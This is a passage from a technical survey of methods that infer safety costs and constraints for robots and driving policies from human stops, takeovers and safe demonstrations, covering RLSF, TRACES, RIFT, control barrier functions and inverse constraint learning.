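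Stops are also poor evidence of how severe a danger is. An immediate cost of 5 leads to a stop 99.3% of the time and a cost of 50 practically always, so a dented bumper and a pedestrian's death look almost the same in a log of stops. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, learn about severity by asking a person to sort example runs into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and to say roughly how the gaps between the groups compare.

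In one simulated world, the penalty was 10 points for entering a forbidden region and 100 for entering a worse one. The inferred penalties came much closer to the true ones when the simulated expert also said that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. Papadimitriou and Brown point out that earlier methods of constraint inference can't recover such differences in severity. They include in this group the method from *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023), which relies only on sparse expert interventions.

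### One label for a whole run

A stop marks the moment when a person intervened, but someone who reviews recordings afterwards may report only that a run was unsafe, so the learner has to work out which part was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF) for this case. An evaluator labels a segment of a run unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, and every state has a cost of either 0 or 1.

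If $p(s,a)$ is the probability that a state and action are safe, a segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Even if $p$ is 0.99 at every step, the product over a thousand steps is about 0.00004, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF therefore gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the states. With unlimited data, the classifier's estimate of $p(s,a)$ is the fraction of times that state and action occur in safe segments. The cost is 1 if this fraction is below one half.

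Suppose a harmless slip road leads to a motorway junction where cars often merge too aggressively. If the slip road occurs in 20 safe segments and 80 unsafe ones, $p$ is 0.2 and RLSF gives it a cost of 1. If the evaluator is reliable, RLSF can't make the opposite error of giving an unsafe state a cost of 0, because an unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues conclude that a policy within the limit on the inferred cost also meets the limit on the true cost, provided that the feedback covers every state. However, RLSF can still mark safe states as unsafe, and only labelling states individually is guaranteed to prevent this.

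Whole-run labels also need a mix of safe and unsafe runs. In a driving simulator, nearly every long segment from the untrained policy would have been unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues had to use a label for each state. They did the same in four tasks with small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly.

The other seven tasks used one label per episode. In six of them, RLSF earned 65% to 94% of the reward that a standard method, given the true cost, earned in its best run, with violations on at most 1.9% of steps. The lower reward is consistent with the expected overcaution. In one of these tasks, performance improved when the limit was loosened to compensate, but nobody can know in advance how much loosening is safe.

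Labelling every run would take too long, so RLSF shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states that don't appear in any earlier labelled run. It requests fewer labels as the policy stabilizes. Choosing runs this way worked better than picking them at random or picking those where the classifier was least certain. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well RLSF works when human evaluators make mistakes.

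### Spreading blame over the steps

RLSF must be given the limit on cost, though not the cost itself. The method in Low and Kumar's *TRACES* needs neither. In their example, leaving the lane may be acceptable for a car avoiding a pothole at low speed, but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person can accept or reject the whole drive without knowing how many seconds outside the lane are too many.

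TRACES trains a network to estimate the probability $P_t$ that a run has not broken the unknown rule by step $t$. It assumes that a violation can't be undone, so $P_t$ never rises. The cost of step $t$ is the drop in $\ln P$ from the previous step, $-\ln(P_t/P_{t-1})$.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) solve a similar problem for a fixed log, where the learner can't ask for more labels. A run's total cost is 1 if it was stopped and 0 otherwise. A network predicts this total from the steps so far, and each step's cost is the rise in the prediction at that step. The last step also gets the remainder, so the costs add up to the correct total.

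A short run shows the difference. A car follows a lorry, closes the gap and pulls out into the oncoming lane, where the supervisor stops it because of a near-collision. Suppose both methods make the same predictions, so the predicted cost is $1-P_t$.

| Step | Estimated chance of no violation, $P_t$ | Cost in TRACES | Cost by redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lorry | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
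| Closes the gap | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pulls out | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Near-collision and stop | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| **Total** | | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Both methods assign cost to the decision to pull out, although the stop came a step later. Redistribution also assigns nearly half of the cost to the final step, because the network's prediction of the outcome was still uncertain.

Low and Kumar tested TRACES on 12 simulated tasks. A hidden rule rejected runs whose true cost exceeded 25. TRACES kept the average cost below 25 in every task. In six of eight tasks, it needed fewer labelled runs than RLSF, which was given the limit. For a simulated hopping robot, for example, TRACES used 2,993 labels and RLSF used 6,690. These counts exclude the labelled data that both methods had trained on beforehand.

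Low and Kumar also tried the more obvious approach of estimating a cost and a limit together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also treats both as unknown. In Low and Kumar's version, the probability that a run is safe rises with the estimated limit minus the run's estimated total cost. Their version failed in several tasks, and the hopping robot's average true cost reached 284.

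TRACES instead requires a policy whose runs are acceptable at least 90% of the time. This requirement is easier to interpret than a limit on an undefined quantity, but it treats slight and disastrous breaches the same.

The inferred costs don't always match the true ones. In the tests, they tended to peak within five steps after the true total passed 25, with smaller peaks at other costly moments. The 26th unit of cost caused the run to be rejected, though it did no more harm than the first. Low and Kumar therefore describe the inferred costs as surrogates for controlling the machine. The inferred costs also depend on the run's history, so the policy needs a running summary of it as an extra input.

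Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged, because every run keeps its total cost and so every policy keeps its expected cost. This holds even if the network assigns costs to the wrong steps, so the proof doesn't show that it assigns them correctly. The proof also assumes that costs are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost from step 100 to step 50 raises its weight from 0.37 to 0.61, which would make a limit on discounted cost stricter.

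In practice, learning gets easier when costs appear throughout a run. Gelo and colleagues tested this on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold. They found no significant loss of reward on the highway ($p=0.35$), but they had so few training runs that they could have missed a moderate loss.

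Maps of the costs learned from the original stop labels showed high values only next to other vehicles. After redistribution, high values extended back along the approach. The resulting maps look much like the danger zone that a misjudged discount creates. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds situations that tend to precede a violation but does not establish what causes it. The method will therefore assign part of the cost to a harmless manoeuvre that usually comes before a dangerous one.

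They also moved the stops on the highway up to 15 steps earlier or later and, in a separate test, flipped 20% of the labels. Violations rose less than with the unprocessed labels or with a classifier of dangerous states. But human reaction delays only make stops later, while these shifts were random, so early and late stops could partly cancel out.

### Charging for each takeover

Peng and colleagues count each step under the instructor's control as one unit of cost, instead of inferring a cost function, and set a limit $C$ on the expected total per episode. $C$ therefore limits the amount of help. If $C$ is 10, a ten-step rescue from a near-collision reaches the limit, and so do ten one-step nudges towards the centre of the lane.

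The meaning of the limit also depends on the instructor. In the main experiments, the instructor is a ready-made driving policy that takes over when it would have chosen the student's action with a probability below a threshold $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ makes the instructor take over more often, so the same driving has a higher cost. An inattentive human instructor would lower the cost, and a student could stay within the limit simply because the instructor didn't step in.

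A limit on takeovers also doesn't set a limit on accidents. After training, the students drove alone in 50 unfamiliar scenes. They completed 85% of their trips, compared with the instructor's 86%, and averaged 0.56 collisions per trip, compared with the instructor's 1.26. An engineer could not have predicted either number from the choice of $C$.

Takeovers worked very well as a training signal. Students that received no reward for driving, and learned only from the instructor's actions and the cost of takeovers, completed 79% of their trips. Without the limit on takeovers, students headed straight for the edge of the road and completed none. Success fell to 57% when a simple written rule, based only on the distance to other vehicles and the edge of the road, replaced the instructor's judgement about when to take over.

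Peng and colleagues ran a small trial with a human instructor on a single map. The student reached a 90% success rate in 15,000 steps, while a standard constrained method that learned from collisions took 185,000 steps to do about as well.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) bases the cost of a takeover on how much the human's action differs from the machine's, so a small steering correction gets a lower cost than a swerve in the opposite direction. A fixed cost for every takeover would ignore how wrong the machine was. When the study's human subjects took over rarely and then drove for a long time, the log contained fewer costs and the trained car succeeded less often than when they intervened frequently.

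## What avoiding interventions leaves undetermined

A learner penalized for every intervention can avoid the penalty by doing its task well, but it can often also avoid it by doing nothing useful. Peng and colleagues' student drivers could learn where to go by copying the instructor's actions. Luo and colleagues' learner has no task reward, only a penalty of −1 before each intervention. Pronovost and colleagues use geometry to work out which policies such a learner might learn.

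### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so each entry is a share of the machine's (discounted) time. The expected intervention rate multiplies each share by the probability that the supervisor intervenes there:

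$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,h(s,a)$$

If a robot spends 2% of its time on a staircase where the supervisor steps in half the time, the staircase adds 0.01 to the intervention rate. This rate is linear in the occupancy measure $d$. If the robot follows policy A on 30% of its runs and policy B on the rest, its occupancy measure and intervention rate are both 30:70 averages of those for A and B. Expected reward is also linear in $d$.

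*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A linear function over a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same fact for rewards, since the policies that maximise a given reward also form a face.

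The policies with the fewest interventions therefore form a face $F$, and a learner that only avoids interventions has no reason to prefer one point on $F$ to another. How much this matters depends on the largest difference in true reward $r$ between two points on the face:

$$\Delta=\max_{d,d'\in F}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

Interventions are highly informative if $\Delta$ is small, because every policy on the face then earns within $\Delta$ of the best one there.

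### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three routes at the start of each trip. The first leads to the customer and earns a reward of 1. The second leads to an empty lobby, where the robot circles harmlessly and earns nothing. The third leads to a staircase, where the supervisor always stops it. The occupancy measure is the share of trips on each route, and the possible shares form a triangle with one route at each corner.

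The intervention rate equals the share of trips to the staircase, so it reaches its minimum of zero along the whole edge between the customer and the lobby. The reward on this edge runs from 1 for a robot that always delivers to 0 for one that never does, so $\Delta=1$, the worst possible value. More data wouldn't help, because further trips would only confirm that both routes are free of interventions.

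Small changes in the supervisor's behaviour can change the outcome completely.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Routes with the fewest interventions | $\Delta$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot only at the staircase | Any mix of customer and lobby | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Also steps in on 20% of trips to the lobby | Customer | 0 | 1 |
| Stops the robot at the staircase and, needlessly, on 10% of trips to the customer | Lobby | 0 | 0 |

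Real supervisors may often resemble the one who steps in at the lobby, since people in the *Q-OIL* study tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. Their behaviour depended on the last few steps as well as the current one, so the geometric argument applies to them only if the state includes those steps.

The needless stops show a weakness in the definition. $\Delta$ is zero, so these interventions count as fully informative, but a robot that avoids them never delivers anything. This can happen because $\Delta$ only measures differences between policies on the face, and a supervisor who stops good behaviour can exclude every good policy from the face.

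### How a tolerant supervisor permits loitering

Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor usually steps in when the robot's action is worse than the supervisor's by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. A robot that waits one step and then acts perfectly keeps 99% of the value it had, so a single wait never loses more than 0.01. With $\delta=0.01$, the robot can wait forever without exceeding the tolerance.

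Luo and colleagues' own guarantee allows for this. They prove that the learner falls short of the best possible return by at most the supervisor's own shortfall plus

$$\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how often the learner's choices differ from the supervisor's. If the supervisor is perfect and the robot always waits, $\epsilon=1$ and the bound is $0.01/0.01=1$, which is the entire reward. They also show that the set of policies that avoid intervention can only grow as the tolerance increases. (The lemma itself has this the wrong way round, but the proof is clear.)

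Their good results came from more favourable conditions. In a small grid world, the reward penalized every step off one route, so the interventions singled out that route and the learner found it. On the walking task, the learner scored 103 with a weak expert whose interventions followed an accurate value function, but only 34 when the value function came from poor data. The simulated learners also began with 10 to 50 expert runs in memory. Those runs carried no reward, so they didn't change which policies had the fewest interventions, but they probably made useful policies easier to find.

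In the *Q-OIL* study, Luo and colleagues' method failed to learn either of two simulated tasks within the allotted steps when four people supervised it. HIL-SERL also failed, even though it receives a task reward, so a lack of task information may not be the reason.

### Unblocked actions that make an intervention unavoidable

If at least one policy avoids every intervention, a list of permitted actions for each state describes the whole face. Pronovost and colleagues call the decision problem restricted to these states and actions the intervention-constrained Markov decision process. A policy avoids every intervention exactly when it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits.

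One way to build the list of permitted actions is to start with all actions and delete those that might trigger an intervention. Some states may then have no actions left, so every action that might lead to one of those states is deleted too, even if the supervisor lets that action pass. Repeating this step until nothing changes leaves the permitted actions.

In the braking example, a car at full speed has to start braking at 70 metres to stay out of the last 45. If the supervisor takes over at 45 metres whatever the speed, the list has to exclude coasting at full speed at 60 metres, even though nobody intervenes there. The 45-metre line plays the same role here as the wall does in the unavoidable-failure set.

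Luo and colleagues' learner can learn this without a list, because the Bellman equation propagates the −1 at the 45-metre line back to the actions that made it inevitable.

The list excludes any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an intervention. On an icy road, every action might carry such a risk, in which case no policy avoids all interventions and the list is empty. The face of policies with the fewest interventions still exists, but tiny differences in risk now determine which policies are on it. Needless interventions have the same effect, as on the route to the customer.

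### Breaking the tie with an earlier policy

Something other than the interventions has to settle the choice between the customer and the lobby. Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy $\pi_0$, which is a partly competent policy from earlier training. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), charges the learner for interventions and for departing from the prior:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-h(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

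$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learner's action probabilities match the prior's and grows as they differ more. The weight $\omega$ is small, so avoiding interventions takes priority.

For a single choice of route, the solution is $\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-h(a)/\omega}$. Suppose that under the prior, the robot goes to the customer on 60% of trips, to the lobby on 10% and to the staircase on 30%. The new shares are 74%, 12% and 14% with $\omega=1$, and 86%, 14% and almost zero with $\omega=0.1$. The interventions reduce trips to the staircase, but the prior alone determines the six-to-one ratio between the customer and the lobby. If the robot always takes its most probable action, it now delivers on every trip.

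In a longer task, as $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT's solution becomes the policy that, using only permitted actions, maximises the total of $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ plus a bonus for randomness. The logarithm of the prior thus substitutes for the missing task reward. If the prior's usual path includes a forbidden action, the learner looks for a detour whose actions are still fairly probable under the prior, rather than only rescaling the prior's probabilities in each state.

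RIFT computes this with residual Q-learning, which treats the prior as the best policy for some unknown reward and learns only how much the values change when the intervention penalty is added. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that the method also works for priors that only imitate demonstrations, because it doesn't require knowing the original reward. *MEReQ* (2024) also keeps a prior policy, but uses interventions to infer an additional reward that represents the person's preferences.

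Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under RIFT's objective has a lower intervention rate than the prior, unless the prior is already on the face. They don't prove that it does the task better. The policy still depends on the prior, so a robot whose prior prefers the lobby will mostly go there. Pronovost and colleagues also show that no tie-breaking rule works for every task, because if the face contains at least two points, some reward function makes another point better than the one the rule picks.

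### Landing or staying off the ground

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The simulated supervisor was an optimal policy trained on the true reward, and it could stop a run but not give demonstrations. The prior policies imitated recorded runs of the same optimal policy, with varying success. Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with Luo and colleagues' method, which amounts to setting $\omega=0$.

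In one test, the supervisor stopped the lander only if it was descending too fast for its height. RIFT and the learner without a prior both avoided interventions, but RIFT landed while the other stayed away from the ground. The behavior of the learner without a prior also varied widely between training runs, as would be expected if many policies avoid interventions equally well.

Pronovost and colleagues also varied the tolerance of a value-gap supervisor on Lunar Lander and two simulated walking robots. RIFT did better throughout, especially when the supervisor was tolerant and the prior was good. On the running robot Half Cheetah, the learner without a prior bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's policy ran faster.

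RIFT can produce behaviours that did not appear in the data that produced its prior. When the supervisor also stopped some of the descents that the optimal policy would make, RIFT approached the pad more slowly than either the prior or the optimal policy. If a landing attempt failed, it sometimes circled back for another.

But the prior didn't make up for everything the supervisor overlooked. When the supervisor's rule covered only the lander's horizontal state, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the rule didn't prevent.

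### Late, missed and needless stops

RIFT is the method that kept its high success rate in the delayed-stop test described earlier. A delay makes it harder to tell which action caused the stop, and the prior helps because it already favours reasonable actions.

Pronovost and colleagues also added random errors to the stops. The table gives success rates on Lunar Lander.

| Errors by the supervisor | Without a prior | RIFT |
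|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of otherwise successful runs | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops 95% of them | 38% | 85% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of them | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop, the average penalty on those steps falls from 1 to 0.01, but it still discourages the learner from taking them. A needless stop does more harm because it ends the run before the learner can see what would have come next. When 99% of good runs end this way, RIFT loses its advantage. The two success rates in the last row have margins of error of 17 and 24 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the methods there.

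These errors were random, unlike those of real supervisors. If a person makes the systematic error of always stopping the robot at the same harmless doorway, the robot can avoid the penalty for being stopped there only by avoiding the doorway.

How the algorithm treats the end of a run also matters. Ainsworth and colleagues describe an emergency stop after which the machine receives no further reward. If the state after the stop would have been worth 20 points, losing them is a far larger penalty than the −1 for the intervention. RIFT therefore still counts the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had only been interrupted. When Pronovost and colleagues treated stops as the end of the run, the lander learned to avoid stops even with the intervention penalty set to zero, and its success rate fell sharply.

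### What the prior has to contribute

RIFT's advantage depends on the prior containing task knowledge that the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It succeeded in nearly half of its landings, but further training with RIFT barely changed that figure. The prior already avoided interventions and had no information about how to choose among the policies that avoid them. A prior that picks every action with equal probability doesn't help either, because RIFT then has the same objective as the method without a prior.

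In the successful experiments, the prior and the supervisor came from the same optimal policy, so they agreed about the task by design. A robot in a home or factory might have a prior trained for a different job. No people took part in these experiments, and the supervisors intervened only according to a programmed rule, unaffected by mood or fatigue.

Methods for real robots also get task information from sources other than interventions. *BEE* (2026) trains a small policy to correct the proposals of a frozen vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *BEE* had the highest success rate and the lowest human intervention rate of the methods compared on three real manipulation tasks. *GAINS* (2026) learns from late and inconsistent human interventions, but receives a separate reward for completing the task.

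### Enough for a constraint

A tie between the customer and the lobby is a problem if interventions have to define the task, but it is desirable if they only have to define a constraint, because a safety rule should exclude the staircase and leave the choice of destination open. A given supervisor permits the same actions for every task, so an engineer can supply a reward for the task at hand and maximise it over the face $F$. This optimisation problem is a CMDP with the intervention rule $h$ as its cost and a limit of zero.

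*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses an ordinary reward to define the task and a separate penalty to discourage interventions. When the learner proposes an action that is too risky compared with what a backup policy would do, the backup policy takes over. The learner treats this as the end of the run, with a penalty of −1. Because the interventions are automatic, the design requires a measure of risk that a human supervisor would otherwise have to provide.

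Interventions that are ideal for teaching a task can make a bad constraint. The supervisor who also steps in on 20% of trips to the lobby teaches the robot to make deliveries even if it gets no other reward. But if the robot's next job is to clean the lobby, a limit of zero interventions keeps it out. The supervisor who stops the robot only at the staircase teaches it nothing about deliveries, but the resulting constraint works for both jobs.

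Many interventions in real logs probably teach the task. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that are safe but make no progress as the main drain on human supervisors. Its system detects these stalls and recovers from them automatically, which cut the human intervention rate from 34% to 15% across five tasks with a real robot arm. If software handles most stalls, the remaining human interventions may be better evidence about danger.

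A block also has an advantage over a safe demonstration because it marks a particular action as forbidden, whereas many different constraints can explain the demonstration equally well. But the learner still has to estimate $h$ from the situations in its log, and it can't rule out dangers that the supervisor never had to stop.

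## Control barrier functions fitted to safe demonstrations

Interventions are rare, but recordings of people driving, flying or handling objects safely are plentiful. Although these recordings contain no forbidden actions, they show states from which someone managed to stay safe. Control engineers can use them to fit a control barrier function, a score whose sign shows whether the machine is in a safe set. Limiting how fast the score can fall keeps the machine in that set. This method usually requires a good model of how the machine moves, but it can provide a proof that the machine will stay in the set, which neither a Blocker nor an inferred cost offers.

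### The barrier condition and the filter

A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. (The letter is conventional, and this $h$ is unrelated to the intervention rule.) The safe set must not overlap the failure set. Never letting $h$ fall would keep the machine safe, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is too restrictive for most tasks. The usual condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

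$$\max_a\;\dot h(s,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(s)$$

Here $\dot h(s,a)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In every state of the safe set, at least one available action must meet this condition. If the machine always takes such an action, $h$ never drops below $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h_0$ is its starting value, so $h$ never reaches zero.

For the braking car, a natural choice of $h$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

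$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At a distance of $d=45$ metres, a speed of $v=20$ m/s and a maximum braking rate of $b=8$ m/s², $h$ is $45-25=20$. If the car brakes at rate $a$, then $\dot h=-v+va/b=-20+2.5a$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the condition becomes $-20+2.5a\ge-10$, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

The safety filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$ that satisfies the condition:

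$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha h(s)$$

The filter brakes at 4 m/s² if the driver is coasting and changes nothing if the driver is already braking at 6 m/s². If the driver never brakes, the filter's braking rises to about 5.2 m/s² and then eases off as the car slowly approaches the wall without touching it. On many machines, as here, the action affects the motion linearly. Choosing the filter's output is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to check every action.

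The rate constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter steps in. At 20 m/s, it starts to brake at 65 metres if $\alpha=0.5$, at 45 metres if $\alpha=1$, and at just over 25 metres if $\alpha$ is very large. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared gradual and last-moment filters with 83 people in a racing simulator. The software corrected the human, the reverse of a takeover. Drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with the gradual filter, which was at least as robust as the last-moment one.

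A function can be positive in every safe state and still fail as a barrier. Suppose an engineer uses the distance alone, $h=d$. Then $\dot h=-v$ however hard the car brakes at that instant. Ten metres from the wall at 20 m/s, $h$ is 10, but the condition requires $-20\ge-5$, which is false whatever the car does. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, make a similar objection to an earlier method that trained a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Its training didn't ensure that any action could keep the machine in the states classified as safe. The same objection applies to a Blocker trained only on the last moment before an accident.

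### From safe trajectories to a proof

Robey and colleagues start from the machine's equations of motion and a set of expert state-action pairs $(s_i,a_i)$. They also assume that the engineer can describe the failure set, for example as the states in which two aircraft are closer than a minimum distance. The method learns a region in which the machine can remain indefinitely without failing.

Since the expert data contains only safe states, a function that is positive everywhere could fit it. The method therefore has to create its own negative examples. It draws a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every expert state, and together the balls form a tube around the trajectories. It then samples points from a thin layer just outside the tube and labels them unsafe. These labels are based on the lack of expert data there rather than on observed accidents, so many of the points may be harmless.

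The barrier function has to satisfy three families of inequalities, each with a positive margin $m$.

| Samples | Inequality | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert states | $h(s_i)\ge m_{\text{safe}}$ | The safe set contains states the expert visited |
| Artificial samples in the layer | $h(s_j)\le-m_{\text{edge}}$ | The safe set ends inside the tube |
| Expert states with their actions | $\dot h(s_i,a_i)+\alpha h(s_i)\ge m_{\text{rate}}$ | Some action meets the barrier condition |

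The third family requires no search for a safe action, because the expert's action shows that one exists. Among the functions that satisfy all three families, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest norm, which favours smooth functions. The first inequality does not apply to expert states very close to the layer, since $h$ needs some distance to fall from $m_{\text{safe}}$ to $-m_{\text{edge}}$.

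So far the inequalities hold only at the samples. To extend them to the points in between, the proof limits how fast $h$ can change. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a bound known as a Lipschitz constant, and every point in the layer lies within $\bar\varepsilon$ of a sample. Then at any point in the layer

$$h\le-m_{\text{edge}}+L\bar\varepsilon$$

which is negative if $\bar\varepsilon<m_{\text{edge}}/L$. The same reasoning covers the barrier condition. If the left side of the third inequality changes by at most $L_q$ per unit of distance, the condition holds throughout the tube as long as $\varepsilon\le m_{\text{rate}}/L_q$. A similar bound guarantees that the safe set has a minimum size. Together, these conditions turn a fit into a guarantee that a filtered machine which starts in the safe set stays there, provided that the equations of motion are correct.

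With dense sampling, the number of samples grows roughly as $(r/\varepsilon)^n$, where $r$ is the width of the region, $\varepsilon$ is the spacing between samples, and $n$ is the number of state variables. Halving the spacing takes four times as many samples with two variables and 64 times as many with six. Using a neural network is harder still because the proof requires a bound on how fast the network's slope changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to get one except by sampling. When they train a network, they also replace the inequalities with hinge losses like those in Expert Intervention Learning, so the trained network may violate some of the inequalities.

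### A ring and two aircraft

In the first experiment, a point moves in a plane and must keep both coordinates at or below 1. The expert circled the origin at radii between 0.27 and 0.33, and further trajectories returned to this band from either side. Samples were at most 0.017 apart in the tube and 0.033 apart in the layer. With $m_{\text{edge}}=0.3$ and $m_{\text{rate}}=0.01$, the proof therefore holds for $L$ up to 9 but $L_q$ only up to 0.6. The fitted function passed all the checks.

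The resulting safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It is provably safe but very small compared with the region that is actually safe, which also includes the hole and a large area outside the ring. To fix the hole, Robey and colleagues propose leaving out the artificial samples wherever the machine would have to pass through the safe set to reach danger. Only more demonstrations help with the area outside. In simulation, the filter pulled the point back to the ring from well beyond the tube, where the proof doesn't apply.

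The second experiment used two simulated aircraft that would collide without a filter. One barrier function came from 400 runs of an automatic controller, and another from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. Both kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, although a barrier function derived by hand let them pass closer together. Human demonstrations can thus be good enough for this method, but here people supplied only the safe flights. The unsafe samples came from the known minimum-distance rule, with 10% added to the distance.

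### Inverse constraint learning as a game

If nobody can write down the failure set, the boundary of the safe set has to be inferred another way. Inverse constraint learning infers it from the routes an expert passes up even though they would have earned more reward, since those routes were probably forbidden.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set this up as a game between two algorithms. Both know the task reward $r$ and have trajectories from an expert policy $\pi_E$. The policy player looks for the most rewarding policy that costs no more than the expert's under the current constraint $c$:

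$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\;G_r(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi')\le J_c(\pi_E)$$

The constraint player then chooses, from a given class of functions, the constraint that best separates the policies found so far from the expert:

$$c=\arg\max_{c'}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J_{c'}(\pi_i)-J_{c'}(\pi_E)\big)$$

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall to its charger, and the straight line runs over the top of a staircase. The expert walks around it. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the policy player takes the straight line. The constraint player then puts a cost on the squares along this route that the expert avoided. The policy player finds a slightly longer shortcut over the corner of the staircase, and the constraint player puts a cost on that too. This continues until no permitted route is shorter than the expert's.

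Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from this process leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. But the guarantee covers only behaviour in the demonstrated task, and the constraint can still be wrong.

Suppose the hall also has a storeroom, which nobody crossing to the charger has any reason to enter. A constraint that forbids only the staircase leads to the same best route as one that also forbids the storeroom, so we can't tell which is right from recordings of this task, however many we have. In practice, algorithms tend to learn the stricter constraint. Many reinforcement learning methods reward some randomness, so the policy player occasionally visits every square it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every square the expert never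 visited, including the storeroom.

For a unique answer, Kim and colleagues need as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions. Each expert must be able to get more reward without the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A hall with 100 squares and four possible moves from each would require 400 such experts. Demonstrations of several tasks narrow the possibilities, but the researchers consider exact recovery a distraction for realistic problems.

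With an ideal expert, forbidding everything unvisited gives a meaningful result. Qadri and colleagues prove this for a single round of the game. The best classifier for separating the learner's states from the expert's is

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\pi}(s)}{\rho_{E}(s)}$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in state $s$. If the learner spends twice as much time in a state as the expert, the score is 0.69. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite. Now suppose the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every state from which it can still avoid failure. The states with an infinite score are then exactly the unavoidable-failure set.

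A barrier function must also exclude this set, so inverse constraint learning and barrier functions combine well in theory. But real experts leave many safe states unvisited. Even in Qadri and colleagues' simulation, with about 200 start-goal combinations, the inferred set contained errors, which they attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

### Labelling data for a neural barrier function

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the inferred constraint to label data. Instead of a reward, they use a reference controller that steers towards the goal and ignores safety. The expert follows this controller except where doing so would be dangerous, so a departure from it is evidence of danger. The method also requires the equations of motion.

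Each round of training has four steps:

1. The reference controller drives from random starting points, and the current constraint labels every state it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. A neural network learns a barrier function from these labels, with hinge losses for the same three families of inequalities that Robey and colleagues use.
3. The reference controller drives again, this time with the new barrier function as a filter.
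4. The constraint network trains to output $+1$ on the states from these filtered drives and $-1$ on the expert's states.

If the filtered drives still enter places the expert avoided, the fourth step raises the constraint's output there, and the next barrier function keeps the machine out. To save time, the main experiments replaced the barrier function with a simple search over possible actions in every round but the last.

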